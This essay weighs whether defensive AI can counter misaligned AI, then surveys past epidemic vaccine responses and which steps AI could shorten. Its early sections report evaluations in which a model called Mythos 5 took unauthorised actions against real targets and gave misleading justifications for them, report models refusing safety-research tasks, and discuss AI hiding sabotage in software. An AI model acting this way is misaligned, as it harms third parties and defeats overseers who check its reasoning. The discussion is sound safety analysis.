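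Finnveden objected that the analogy understated the staff's power. A few charities can't make OpenAI change course, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and a company's power over its own AI is closer to theirs. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI. He had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it and were worried about China, while a few junior employees had suspicions. That narrows the disagreement to whether the people in charge would be suspicious before they had proof.

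Davidson's check would be more informative if two separate groups of experts each made a list. Experts also miss good ideas, and if their two lists differ from each other as much as the AI's list differs from either, an idea missing from the AI's list means very little. A major advantage of the check is that it doesn't need a second trustworthy AI, but it does need experts who can recognise a good defence.

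It also can't detect a defence that the AI built badly, so people have to test the product. They can test an air filter without trusting its designer by filling a room with harmless particles and counting how many remain. Moderna's phase 3 trial would have exposed a useless vaccine even if a hostile AI had chosen the antigen. Large software is much harder to check because it can pass every ordinary test and still contain one deliberate flaw. So the sabotage argument is stronger for software than for countermeasures that people can test physically, though a filter secretly designed to let one virus through would still pass a test that didn't include that virus.

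### Yudkowsky's question

By 2025 there were reports of people developing delusions during long conversations with chatbots. In the same Kokotajlo thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asked where the AI was that could talk people out of "AI-induced psychosis", and why nobody had built it beforehand, if defensive AI stays ahead of harmful AI. He noted that he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay. He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences. That was a little unfair, since President Trump had ordered a pause in federal funding for such research two months earlier, though this was five years after the pandemic began.

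Yudkowsky's question applies even without superintelligence or AIs plotting against anyone. In 2025 several companies had capable and reasonably obedient chatbots, and any of them could have tried to build what he was asking for. In his example, the defenders had as many independent, trustworthy AIs as they could want, but the defence was still missing when the harm began because companies had little reason to build it until people had been hurt.

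It is only one example, and a difficult one, because a person with a delusion may not want a tool that argues against it. People also wrote spam filters after spam had become a nuisance, and email remained usable. A late defence is often good enough when the harm is small and people can recover from it. Yudkowsky's question is most worrying for the harms he cares about, which are large and permanent.

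Buterin's essay describes an early version of the personal AI he wants people to use against manipulation, a Taiwanese app called Message Checker that examines messages on the user's own phone for false rumours and dangerous links. Kokotajlo asked who would build an adviser nearly as capable as a superintelligent AI that was trying to persuade people. He argued that OpenBrain's rivals would be too far behind, except perhaps DeepCent, and that American leaders wouldn't and shouldn't trust an adviser from DeepCent. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario and predicted that it would run into trouble at this point, because nobody could build the advisers before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

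### Defenders who have to obey the law

Attackers also have an advantage because they can ignore laws that defenders must follow. An AI working for a criminal, or acting for itself, can copy itself onto computers it has broken into, spend stolen money and trick people into helping. The owner of a defensive AI can't let it do any of this, because the owner is a company or agency that a court can punish.

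The restriction matters most when the danger is on somebody else's computer. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia also clogged networks with traffic, and its creator had no right to enter those computers either. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission before removing hackers' tools from hundreds of American email servers whose owners hadn't done it themselves. It announced the operation six weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the flaws the hackers had used, which is quick for a legal process but very slow if the attacker is an AI.

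Medicine has a similar imbalance. Human trials took 259 of the 342 days before the FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine, but somebody trying to spread a disease doesn't need trials or a regulator's approval.

A misaligned AI might gain influence legally, by selling excellent products and giving good advice, as the AIs in *AI 2027* largely do. Nobody would then have legal grounds to stop it until it attacked. A government could give defensive AI wider powers, for example to enter any computer and look for hostile programs. These powers would threaten everyone's privacy even if the defensive AI worked perfectly, and would make it much more dangerous if it turned out to be misaligned.

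Obeying the law also has advantages. Defenders can raise money openly, hire whoever they need, warn the public and get help from the police. They can ask a bank to freeze an attacker's account or a hosting company to shut down its servers. These advantages are a large part of why criminals don't run most countries, but they help more in a long struggle than in a sudden attack because cooperation takes time to organise.

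### Whether defensive AI does what people ask

There is now evidence on the sixth premise, that the defenders' AI does what they ask of it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), both published in October, examine a security test in which the model Mythos 5 took unauthorised, potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe cases from the company's own testing and everyday work.

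Nine in 43 is not a good estimate of how often a hospital's defensive AI would misbehave, because the test was an exercise in breaking into a network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute also deliberately gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. A separate group of incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September, is even weaker evidence, because the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

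The follow-up experiments have more bearing on defence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model like this could easily mislead a defender who checks it by reading its reasoning or asking about its intentions.

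Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. This gives some support to Demski's suspicion that AIs from different companies may share faults. If they do, a defender who uses one company's model to check another's may get less protection than expected, even if the models are not colluding.

Even so, the sabotage argument is about models that secretly do a task badly, not models that overstep their limits while doing it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for this more directly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and checking whether the models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case, although two Claude models frequently refused to take part. A refusal can leave a defender without help in an emergency,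 but the defender can see it and switch to another model, as Hugging Face did in July. A defender would have no such warning of a flaw that an AI had hidden in a patch, and a model skilled enough to hide one might also behave well in the test.

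## Whether the COVID-19 vaccines are a typical case

Scientists and health agencies have raced to get a vaccine out during an epidemic many times, before COVID-19 and since, and most of those efforts went worse than the COVID-19 programme. People who are optimistic about defensive AI take much of their confidence from that one programme.

The table lists eleven attempts, including COVID-19 for comparison. A vaccine counts as usable once people could get it outside a trial, or once a trial had shown that it worked. The last column gives a judgement on whether enough people got the vaccine early enough to change the course of the outbreak.

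| Episode | Threat recognised | Vaccine usable | Reach | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, US | April 1957 | August 1957 | About 40 million doses by late autumn | Mostly not |
| Swine flu, US | February 1976 | October 1976 | About 45 million people | Yes, but no pandemic came |
| HIV | 1981 | None | Trial volunteers | No |
| H1N1 influenza, US | April 2009 | October 2009 | About 80 million people | Mostly not |
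| Ebola, West Africa | March 2014 | July 2015 | About 6,000 people in a trial | No |
| Zika | February 2016 | None | Trial volunteers | No |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | December 2020 | Over 5 billion people | Not for the first year, but for later waves |
| Mpox, US | May 2022 | May 2022 | About 1.2 million doses | Partly |
| Sudan virus, Uganda | January 2025 | None proven | Patients' contacts, in a trial | The outbreak ended first |
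| Ebola, Kasai (DRC) | September 2025 | September 2025 | Over 47,500 people | Probably |
| Bundibugyo virus, DRC | May 2026 | None by early December | Patients' contacts, in a trial | No |

COVID-19 is the only case in which scientists developed a new kind of vaccine during the emergency and got it to enough people to change the outcome. The influenza vaccines were new versions of a familiar product, and the mpox and Kasai vaccines were already in storage.

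### Influenza

In April 1957 Maurice Hilleman, a virologist at a US Army research institute, read a newspaper report about a wave of influenza in Hong Kong and asked for a sample. Almost nobody he tested had antibodies against the virus, apart from some elderly people. He got the virus to American manufacturers, who had a vaccine ready in August. Four months is still remarkably fast, but cases in the United States peaked in October, before most Americans had received a dose.

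The manufacturers were fast because they already made influenza vaccine every year by growing the virus in hens' eggs, and only had to change the virus. Regulators also don't usually ask for a large efficacy trial of an updated influenza vaccine, the step that took longest for COVID-19, because they can judge the vaccine by the antibodies it produces.

Even so, the 2009 vaccine was late too. American scientists identified the new H1N1 virus in April, and the first people got the vaccine on 5 October. The virus grew slowly in eggs, so manufacturers delivered fewer than 30 million doses by the end of October, though officials had once hoped for well over 100 million. The autumn wave peaked that month. Researchers at the CDC later estimated that the American programme had prevented between 200 and 500 deaths, in a pandemic that killed about 12,000 Americans.

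In 1976 the United States had a swine flu vaccine ready before winter, but it turned out not to be needed. A soldier at Fort Dix died in February of a virus that looked related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress passed a law under which the government took on the legal risk. Vaccinations began on 1 October, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 450 cases among 45 million. The government stopped the programme in December.

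The 1976 programme was one of the better ones in the table at getting a vaccine out quickly, although people remember it as a fiasco. Officials' mistake was to commit to vaccinating everyone before anyone knew whether the virus would spread, when they could have made the vaccine and waited. Any programme that prepares for threats will sometimes make the same mistake, and the political damage can be serious.

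### Trials that ran out of patients

By 2005 Canadian government scientists had an Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys. No company expected to make money from it, and nobody had run a human trial of it when Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014. The first trials began that autumn, and the trial that showed it worked began in Guinea in March 2015.

That trial used "ring vaccination". When somebody fell ill, researchers found that person's contacts and the contacts' own contacts, and offered the whole group the vaccine either immediately or after 21 days. Nobody in the groups offered it immediately developed Ebola ten or more days later, compared with 16 people in the groups that had to wait. But the researchers announced this result in July 2015, after nearly all of the epidemic's 11,300 deaths. Two other large trials, in Liberia and Sierra Leone, could not show whether their vaccines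 worked because cases had almost stopped.

The Zika epidemic also ended before researchers could show whether a vaccine worked. WHO declared an emergency in February 2016 because the virus was causing severe birth defects, and the NIH had a vaccine in human trials by August. A larger trial, with over 2,000 volunteers, began in March 2017. By then the epidemic had collapsed because so many people in the Americas had caught Zika and become immune, and too few volunteers were exposed to the virus to test the vaccine. There is still no licensed Zika vaccine.

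Uganda has twice tried to test a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of the Ebola virus that broke out in West Africa. In 2022 the first trial doses arrived 79 days after the government declared an outbreak, when the last patient had already gone home. In 2025 the doses were already in the country, and the trial started on 3 February, four days after the outbreak was declared, according to IAVI (2025), the non-profit organisation that developed the vaccine. But only 14 people fell ill in the outbreak, far too few to show whether the vaccine works.

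### HIV and mpox

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. A trial in Thailand reported in 2009 that a vaccine had cut infections by 31%, and no trial before or since has done better. HIV mutates quickly within a single patient and hides its genes in the patient's own cells. Almost nobody's immune system clears it, so researchers have no natural recovery to copy.

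Counting only vaccines would miss two other countermeasures that researchers found against HIV. Starting in 1996, 15 years after doctors first described AIDS, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a usually fatal infection into a manageable one. In a 2024 trial, none of the more than 2,000 women who received a twice-yearly injection of the drug lenacapavir caught the virus.

Mpox was the opposite case, because a vaccine existed before the 2022 outbreak. Governments worried about a smallpox attack had paid for it, and American regulators approved it in 2019 for both smallpox and mpox, which is caused by a related virus. When mpox began to spread internationally in May 2022, American health workers could vaccinate contacts that month. But the United States had let more than 20 million doses expire, and many of its remaining doses were in Denmark. Clinics ran short until August, when cases peaked.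 Gay and bisexual men, who were most at risk, had by then also changed their behaviour, so it is hard to say how much the vaccine contributed to the decline. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where mpox had been killing people for decades, received its first doses in September 2024.

### Two Ebola outbreaks in the DRC

In September 2025 the DRC declared an Ebola outbreak in Kasai province. The cause was Zaire virus, the same species as in West Africa, so health workers could use Ervebo, the vaccine from the Guinea trial. *Three months to halt Ebola* (Kahondwa, 2026) reports that 2,000 doses were already in Kinshasa, and that the global stockpile of Ebola vaccine now holds about 500,000 doses. Vaccination began in September. Of the 64 people who fell ill, 45 died, and the government declared the outbreak over on 1 December.

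The vaccine may not fully explain this outcome. Responders also traced contacts, isolated patients and carried out 118 safe burials, and most of the 64 had probably caught the virus before a vaccine could have protected them. The DRC has also ended outbreaks without a vaccine. An outbreak there of Bundibugyo virus, another relative, began and ended in 2012 with 59 cases (WHO, 2026).

Bundibugyo virus caused another outbreak in 2026, in Congo's north-eastern province of Ituri. WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days. A local laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples and found nothing, because that test is designed to detect Zaire virus. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus on 15 May. The outbreak had probably been under way for about two months by then, according to Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating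 in Congo for 2 months* (2026).

Vaccine developers then moved about as fast as they had in 2020. The University of Oxford's vaccine entered its first human trial on 24 July, 70 days after the laboratory identified the virus. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine had reached that stage 65 days after the publication of the genome. Counting from the same starting points, Oxford's vaccine entered an efficacy trial on day 199, 30 November, and Moderna's had entered phase 3 on day 198. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the manufacturer had already made about 620,000 doses.

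By 30 November the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, in the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history. *WHO Greenlights Two Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Vaccine Candidates For Phase 2/3 Trials* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the first results could come in early 2027. So developers can apparently repeat the COVID-19 timetable, at least as far as the efficacy trial, for a disease with a tiny market and in the middle of a war. That timetable was still far too slow for this outbreak. Scientists had also known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, whereas nobody could have started on a COVID-19 vaccine with the virus's genome in hand before January 2020.

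Ervebo, a stockpiled vaccine, might also have helped. Researchers led by Leonie Mayer in Hamburg found that people vaccinated with it had immune cells that also recognised Bundibugyo virus. Mayer gave three reasons in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) why health workers didn't give it to everyone. Nobody knew whether that immune response protected people. After mass vaccination, it would have been impossible to tell whether the vaccine or something else had reduced cases. And if the vaccine failed, people might refuse a better one later.

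These are good reasons to test Ervebo before using it widely, but they don't explain why the test took so long to begin. The first shipment reached Kinshasa on 21 August, and the trial started on 23 October, 161 days after the laboratory identified the virus. Fighting in Ituri must have caused some of the delay, but the 2025 trial in Uganda shows that researchers can start quickly when doses and plans are ready.

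### Why nobody had made the vaccine earlier

Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* attributes the lack of a Bundibugyo vaccine to economics rather than a lack of scientific knowledge. (Gavi is an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries.) Outbreaks were rare and unpredictable, so a company that developed a vaccine might never have sold a dose. Researchers also had other priorities. Mayer said many expected Sudan virus to return first, and that nobody can develop a vaccine against every possible pathogen as a precaution.

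Jean Kaseya, who heads Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, gave a blunter explanation on 22 October. In allAfrica's *Africa CDC Blames Global Neglect for Lack of Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026), he says that if the outbreak had been in Western countries, "vaccines will already be available". This is hard to believe if he meant a vaccine developed since May. He was speaking on day 160, and on the equivalent day in 2020 Moderna's vaccine was still in phase 2, even with American government funding. His claim is much more plausible if he meant a vaccine developed over the previous 19 years. Rich countries had stockpiled an mpox vaccine because they feared a smallpox attack on themselves, while the country with the most mpox had to wait until 2024 to get it.

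### What the faster responses had in common

Prior work on a related pathogen comes closest to being a requirement for a fast vaccine. Influenza manufacturers had the previous year's vaccine, mpox responders had a smallpox vaccine, and Moderna had the stabilised MERS spike. But prior work is not enough on its own. The Ebola vaccine Ervebo had protected monkeys nine years before the West African epidemic, and still came too late because nobody had paid for human trials. In June 2026, the candidate vaccine with the strongest animal evidence against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, was built like Ervebo, but WHO's advisers recommended two others for the efficacy trial in November.

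The lack of an easy immune target explains the failure to develop an HIV vaccine better than anything else does, since researchers have had decades of funding, a large market and plenty of infections for trials. It doesn't explain the other failures. For example, Mayer expects a Bundibugyo vaccine to be relatively straightforward to develop, because Ebola viruses change far less than influenza or HIV.

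A large market and early public money can partly replace each other, and COVID-19 had both. For Bundibugyo, CEPI committed more than $60 million and Gavi up to $40 million only about three weeks after the virus was identified. Their combined commitment was about a tenth of what the US government committed to developing Moderna's vaccine alone. Even a small part of the CEPI and Gavi money would probably have done more good in 2015, because the animal studies and first human trials could have been finished before anyone fell ill.

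Finally, a new vaccine's trial needs enough infections to show whether the vaccine works, as Moderna's did. If health workers contain an outbreak quickly, as they did in Uganda in 2025, researchers can't find out. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put new cases in the DRC at 487 a week in early October, which makes a trial there more likely to record enough infections.

Researchers usually prove that a vaccine works during one outbreak, and people benefit from it in the next. They proved that Ervebo worked during the West African Ebola epidemic, but too late for nearly everyone there. Health workers gave it to more than 300,000 people when Ebola returned to the eastern DRC in 2018, and had it ready for the 2025 outbreak in Kasai. COVID-19 was unusual because it spread widely enough for researchers to prove a vaccine within months and lasted long enough that billions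 of people still needed one afterwards. If an outbreak had spread just as widely but ended in six months, researchers would still have had an excellent vaccine, but it would have saved few people.

### Choosing the reference case

People cite the COVID-19 vaccines as an example partly because they worked. Few people outside the field have heard of the Zika vaccine trials, because they didn't lead to a licensed vaccine. An example chosen because it succeeded can't be used to estimate how often such efforts succeed.

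People forget successes too, especially those that get little coverage, and few newspapers outside Africa wrote much about Kasai. In 2003 health workers stopped SARS with isolation and contact tracing, before anyone had a vaccine. Uganda did the same with Bundibugyo virus in 2026. It imported cases from the DRC in May, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports no new cases in Uganda after 16 July, three months before the vaccine trial began in the DRC. Anyone who judges institutions only by their vaccines will therefore underrate them.

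The table has its own selection problem because most of its episodes are famous. It would be fairer to choose the list by a rule before looking at the results, such as taking every international health emergency WHO has declared since it began using that label in 2009. There have been at least nine. In four of them, one for polio, one for Ebola and two for mpox, a suitable vaccine already existed. In the other five (H1N1 influenza, Ebola in West Africa, Zika, COVID-19 and Bundibugyo virus), somebody had to produce one or prove that one worked. COVID-19 is the only one of those five in which a vaccine clearly changed the outcome on a large scale.

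One success in five is 20%, but five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. If each emergency had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 72%. The rule is also biased towards failure, because WHO declares emergencies only for outbreaks that are already serious. The Kasai outbreak was excluded because it stayed small. Counting every outbreak would create the opposite bias, since many small ones would have ended even without a response.

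A proper study would include outbreaks of all sizes and estimate how each would have gone without the response. It would measure time from the same point in every outbreak, such as the first laboratory identification, and calculate what share of the deaths came after most people at risk could get protection. It would count drugs, tests and contact tracing as well as vaccines. It would also separate threats that already had a countermeasure from those that needed a new one, because the two groups look so different. The result would probably still be too optimistic for a deliberate attack, because nobody in any of these outbreaks was trying to make the vaccine fail.

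It might also be too pessimistic about the future. Before 2020, the fastest anyone had developed a vaccine against a new target was about four years, for Hilleman's mumps vaccine. A forecaster who relied on that record in early 2020 would have expected a COVID-19 vaccine in 2024 at the earliest, and would have been badly wrong because the technology and funding had changed. AI could change the technology again, though even with the AI of 2026, the vaccine in the Bundibugyo epidemic took one day longer than Moderna's to reach its efficacy trial.

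## Which steps of a vaccine response AI can shorten

Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the FDA's authorisation of the vaccine. Instant design would have shortened that period by 0.6%, because the other steps would have taken just as long. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a calculation can save no more than the time that part took.

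To save months, AI would have to shorten the trials and the manufacturing. The table compares Moderna's actual timetable with two hypothetical ones, one with instant design and one with the trials and the first batch each taking half as long.

| Step | Days in 2020 | Instant design | Trials and first batch halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Make and test the first batch | 42 | 42 | 21 |
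| Ship it and give the first dose | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Run the human trials | 259 | 259 | 130 |
| Review the results | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 342 | 340 | 192 |

Halving those two steps would have brought authorisation forward from December to July. But Moderna would have had very little to deliver in July, because it signed its manufacturing agreement with Lonza in May and the first deliveries came about seven months later. In 2020 large-scale production ran alongside the trials and didn't delay authorisation, but with much shorter trials it would have become the slowest step. If AI had also halved those seven months, deliveries could have begun in about August.

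### Detection

The 342 days do not include the weeks when the virus was spreading before anyone had sequenced its genome. In the DRC in 2026, Bundibugyo virus probably spread for about two months before a laboratory identified it. Halving that delay would have saved about a month, compared with the two days it took to design Moderna's vaccine.

AI can help scientists decide which animal viruses to watch. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks progress on the 100 Days Mission. Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes VISTA, a machine-learning system from the University of California, Davis. VISTA picks out strains that seem unusually likely to jump between species, so researchers can monitor those most closely.

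AI can also look for viruses that nobody has thought to test for. A laboratory can sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample, and software can search the millions of fragments for any that resemble sequences from a dangerous virus family or become more common from week to week. Unlike the standard Ebola test that missed Bundibugyo virus, this method doesn't require anyone to specify the virus in advance.

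But somebody still has to collect the samples, and many of the people most exposed to new animal viruses live in places without sewers. Developers of diagnostic tests also struggle to get samples. IPPS and its partners found that over 90% of the people they consulted in the field called access to samples a critical constraint. In 2024 funders spent only about $17 million on developing tests for the priority diseases other than COVID-19. Better software would make each sample more useful, but laboratories would still need funding.

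Officials also have to trust an early warning enough to act on it. A system that monitors thousands of sites for unusual patterns will raise false alarms, and after a few of them a health ministry may wait for more evidence and so lose the days the software saved.

### Design

AI has made the most progress in design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that a general-purpose model used reasoning and ordinary computer code to design small proteins intended to bind a chosen target. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs in the laboratory, and 35 (about 11%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported 19%, though for a partly different set of targets. OpenAI's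 system did better when it redesigned the parts of existing antibody fragments that bind a target, with 128 of 182 new versions (about 70%) binding.

An 11% success rate is usable, because a laboratory can make hundreds of small proteins and discard the failures. But a protein that binds its target is still far from a vaccine. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five targets were all human proteins. A protein that binds one of them might become a drug or part of a diagnostic test. A vaccine has to present a piece of the virus to the immune system and get the body to make its own antibodies, which must block the virus, not just stick to it. A binding test can't show whether a vaccine will do this, whether the protection will last, or whether the vaccine will be safe for millions of healthy people.

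Still, the two-day figure understates how much AI could contribute. The NIH team could design its vaccine so quickly only because researchers had spent years learning to stabilise the spike protein of MERS. For a virus from a family that nobody had studied, that work would begin only after the outbreak. Suppose it took three years, and the other steps took the same 340 days as Moderna's. AI that made design ten times faster would cut the total from 1,435 days to about 450, a reduction of 69%. Researchers have tried for four decades to design an effective HIV vaccine without success, so a better antigen would help far more than a faster trial.

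Scientists can also do the design work before an outbreak. Researchers recently used AI to predict the structures of surface proteins across the whole virus family that includes Zika and dengue, and found previously unknown ways these viruses fuse with cells. CEPI is building an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which will combine data on viruses, trials and regulatory decisions to find promising vaccine candidates. The aim is to have designs ready for every dangerous virus family, so developers can adapt the closest one when a new virus appears.

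AI is making vaccines cheaper to design, but a design still needs a lot of work before it can be tested in people. About two weeks into the response to Bundibugyo virus, several vaccine candidates existed, but IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* noted that none was available in a form suitable for human trials. Funders have to pay for that work in advance, and they have been paying less. In the year to IPPS's latest scorecard, only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases moved up a phase. Research funding for the priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in 2024, and in August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million.

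Vaccine makers need a different kind of prediction for viruses that keep changing. Influenza experts choose the strains for each winter's vaccine about half a year ahead, because manufacturers need that long to make the doses. IPPS reports that the strains chosen by VaxSeer, an AI system from MIT, outperformed WHO's choices in nine of ten past seasons. A good forecast lets manufacturers start earlier on the right product, although manufacturing still takes just as long. Such a forecast could have helped in 2022, when the FDA changed the target for the Omicron boosters partway through their development. However, a forecast based on past evolution may fail against a virus that someone has deliberately altered.

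More good designs also mean more to test, so faster design may move the bottleneck to the trials. If an outbreak causes only enough infections to test three designs, having a hundred excellent ones doesn't help much.

### Testing

Amodei expects AI to replace many of the slow and expensive steps in testing new medicines. In June 2026 he proposed that the FDA and its European counterpart decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods, so that companies don't have to keep running unnecessary tests once the methods work. He writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that candidates often fail. He thinks the present system will become backlogged if AI produces many more candidates, and better ones.

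Some of the replacements he suggests would help a vaccine programme more than others. AI could predict the right dose, so researchers would have fewer doses to compare in early trials. It could also predict whether a product is toxic, which would reduce the need for animal tests. The FDA said in April 2025 that it would phase out these tests for some drugs. Reducing them would save money and spare animals, but it might save few days in an emergency, because animal tests can run alongside manufacturing. Moderna made its first batch while the NIH was still testing the vaccine in mice.

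Amodei also mentions synthetic control arms, which replace some of a trial's placebo group with a simulation based on data from other patients. This can work for a disease that progresses predictably, but it is risky in an epidemic, because the chance of infection changes from week to week. If people start staying home and infections fall by half, a useless vaccine will look 50% effective compared with a simulation based on the earlier infection rate.

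By far the largest saving would come from surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for the result researchers care about. For a vaccine, the measurement would usually be the level of antibodies in a volunteer's blood. Moderna's volunteers needed 42 days to get both doses and build up immunity, so a trial that measured antibodies might take as little as 42 days. The other steps in Moderna's timetable took 83 days, so the total would have been 125 days, and the FDA could have authorised the vaccine in May 2020.

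That would require knowing which antibody level protects people. Researchers usually learn this from an efficacy trial, and there hasn't been one for a new virus. AI might estimate the level from related viruses and from the blood of survivors, but the estimate could be badly wrong. Some HIV vaccines have produced plenty of antibodies without protecting people. A regulator would have better evidence for a familiar virus family, as with the yearly influenza vaccine, than for a virus unlike any seen before.

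A short trial would also provide much less evidence on safety. Even Moderna's phase 3 trial, with about 15,000 people in the vaccine group, would probably have missed a side effect as rare as the paralysis linked to the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which affected about one person in 100,000. A trial of 300 people would probably miss a side effect a hundred times more common. Health agencies could reduce the danger by first vaccinating the people most at risk from the disease and using AI to search their medical records for early signs of side effects, but they would still be learning about those effects from the public instead of from volunteers.

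### Manufacture and delivery

AI helps least with making and moving physical things. Researchers already use machine learning to make mRNA more stable and easier to manufacture, and a vaccine that didn't need a freezer would be much easier to deliver. But a factory still has to buy ingredients, fill vials and check the product. A standard test for contamination takes 14 days because labs have to wait and see whether any microbes grow. AI can't speed up that growth, although a regulator could accept a quicker kind of test.

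Having a factory and a familiar process ready has saved the most time. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford's vaccine. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, give part of the credit to its earlier investment in the technology and in its partnerships with the institute and the university. They hardly mention AI.

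Delivery depends even more on people. Lurie and Kelland say surveillance and contact tracing in the DRC are far too weak to support the rollout of any effective vaccine. Software can plan routes and predict which clinics will run short, but health workers still have to reach people in a war zone, find out whom they have met and persuade them to get vaccinated.

Public trust also takes time to build. Heidi Larson, who studies public confidence in vaccines, argues in LSHTM's *The 100 Days Mission* that scientists and governments did not start talking to the public about COVID-19 vaccines until the rollouts had begun. She thinks they could have reduced people's fears about how quickly the vaccines were developed by explaining earlier which ones were in development and how many years of research lay behind them. If AI shortens development further, health agencies will have even less time to build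 trust.

### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission in 2021, and the G7 and G20 support it. The mission aims to have a vaccine authorised for emergency use and ready to manufacture at scale within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. It also calls for a rapid diagnostic test and a first drug treatment in the same period. It doesn't require the public to be vaccinated by day 100.

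Meeting this deadline requires preparation before day 1. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* lists what is needed: vaccine technology ready for each group of high-threat viruses, agreed plans for rapid manufacturing and regulation, and the ability to respond to an outbreak on the ground. In practice, this means animal studies on related viruses, factories that can switch products, and trial sites with trained staff. AI can speed up much of the research but little of the other preparation.

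In January 2026 IPPS concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". A Bundibugyo virus outbreak tested it four months later. Within three days of the international emergency declaration, CEPI had activated six networks of laboratories and other partners it had set up in advance, and it awarded its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The first volunteer received a dose 80 days after WHO heard of the first cases, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic. On day 100 of the emergency, two vaccines were in phase 1 trials and no regulator had authorised either.

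After the first dose, the response was hardly faster than in 2020, despite six years of progress in AI. In both years, about four months passed between the first volunteer and the efficacy trial, while people ran early trials, studied the results and prepared the next trial. The fighting in Ituri and the lack of money make this an imperfect comparison. Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding, and that the late-stage trials would face "life-threatening delays" without more money, delivered faster.

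They nevertheless think the 100-day goal is within reach if governments invest in advance. CEPI has an interest in saying so because it raises money for the mission. But the Bundibugyo response supports their view of the early steps, which its partners carried out quickly even for a rare disease with almost no market. CEPI (2026) announced in September that Ethiopia, Norway and Britain had pledged $240 million towards its plan for 2027 to 2031.

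### What a vaccine in 100 days might have achieved

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many more people would have survived if the mission had succeeded in 2020. They fitted an epidemic model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome was published. In their main scenario, each country started vaccinating 232 days earlier than it did, with the pace of vaccination and the restrictions unchanged.

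This would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the total. About 4.8 million of those deaths were in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had vaccinated few people before the Delta variant arrived. Rich countries, which had vaccinated most of their people before reopening, would have avoided 1.33 million deaths. If every country had also had enough doses and a health system able to deliver them, the number of deaths prevented would have risen to 11.01 million.

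With an earlier vaccine, governments would probably have lifted their restrictions sooner. In another scenario, rich countries lift restrictions over two months once they have vaccinated 80% of adults, and other countries do so once they have vaccinated 80% of people over 60. The earlier vaccine then prevents 5.76 million deaths, and the average country spends 70 fewer days under restrictions. If governments instead reopen schools first and lift the other restrictions over the following six months, the earlier vaccine prevents 7.12 million deaths.

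Better manufacturing and health systems matter even more when restrictions end early. They raise the number of lives saved from 5.76 million to 9.20 million, and no improvement in vaccine design could have provided that gain of 3.4 million.

Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist who did not work on the study, pointed out that even if the mission had succeeded, over six million people would have died in the first two years. He wants better ways to slow an outbreak while people wait for a vaccine.

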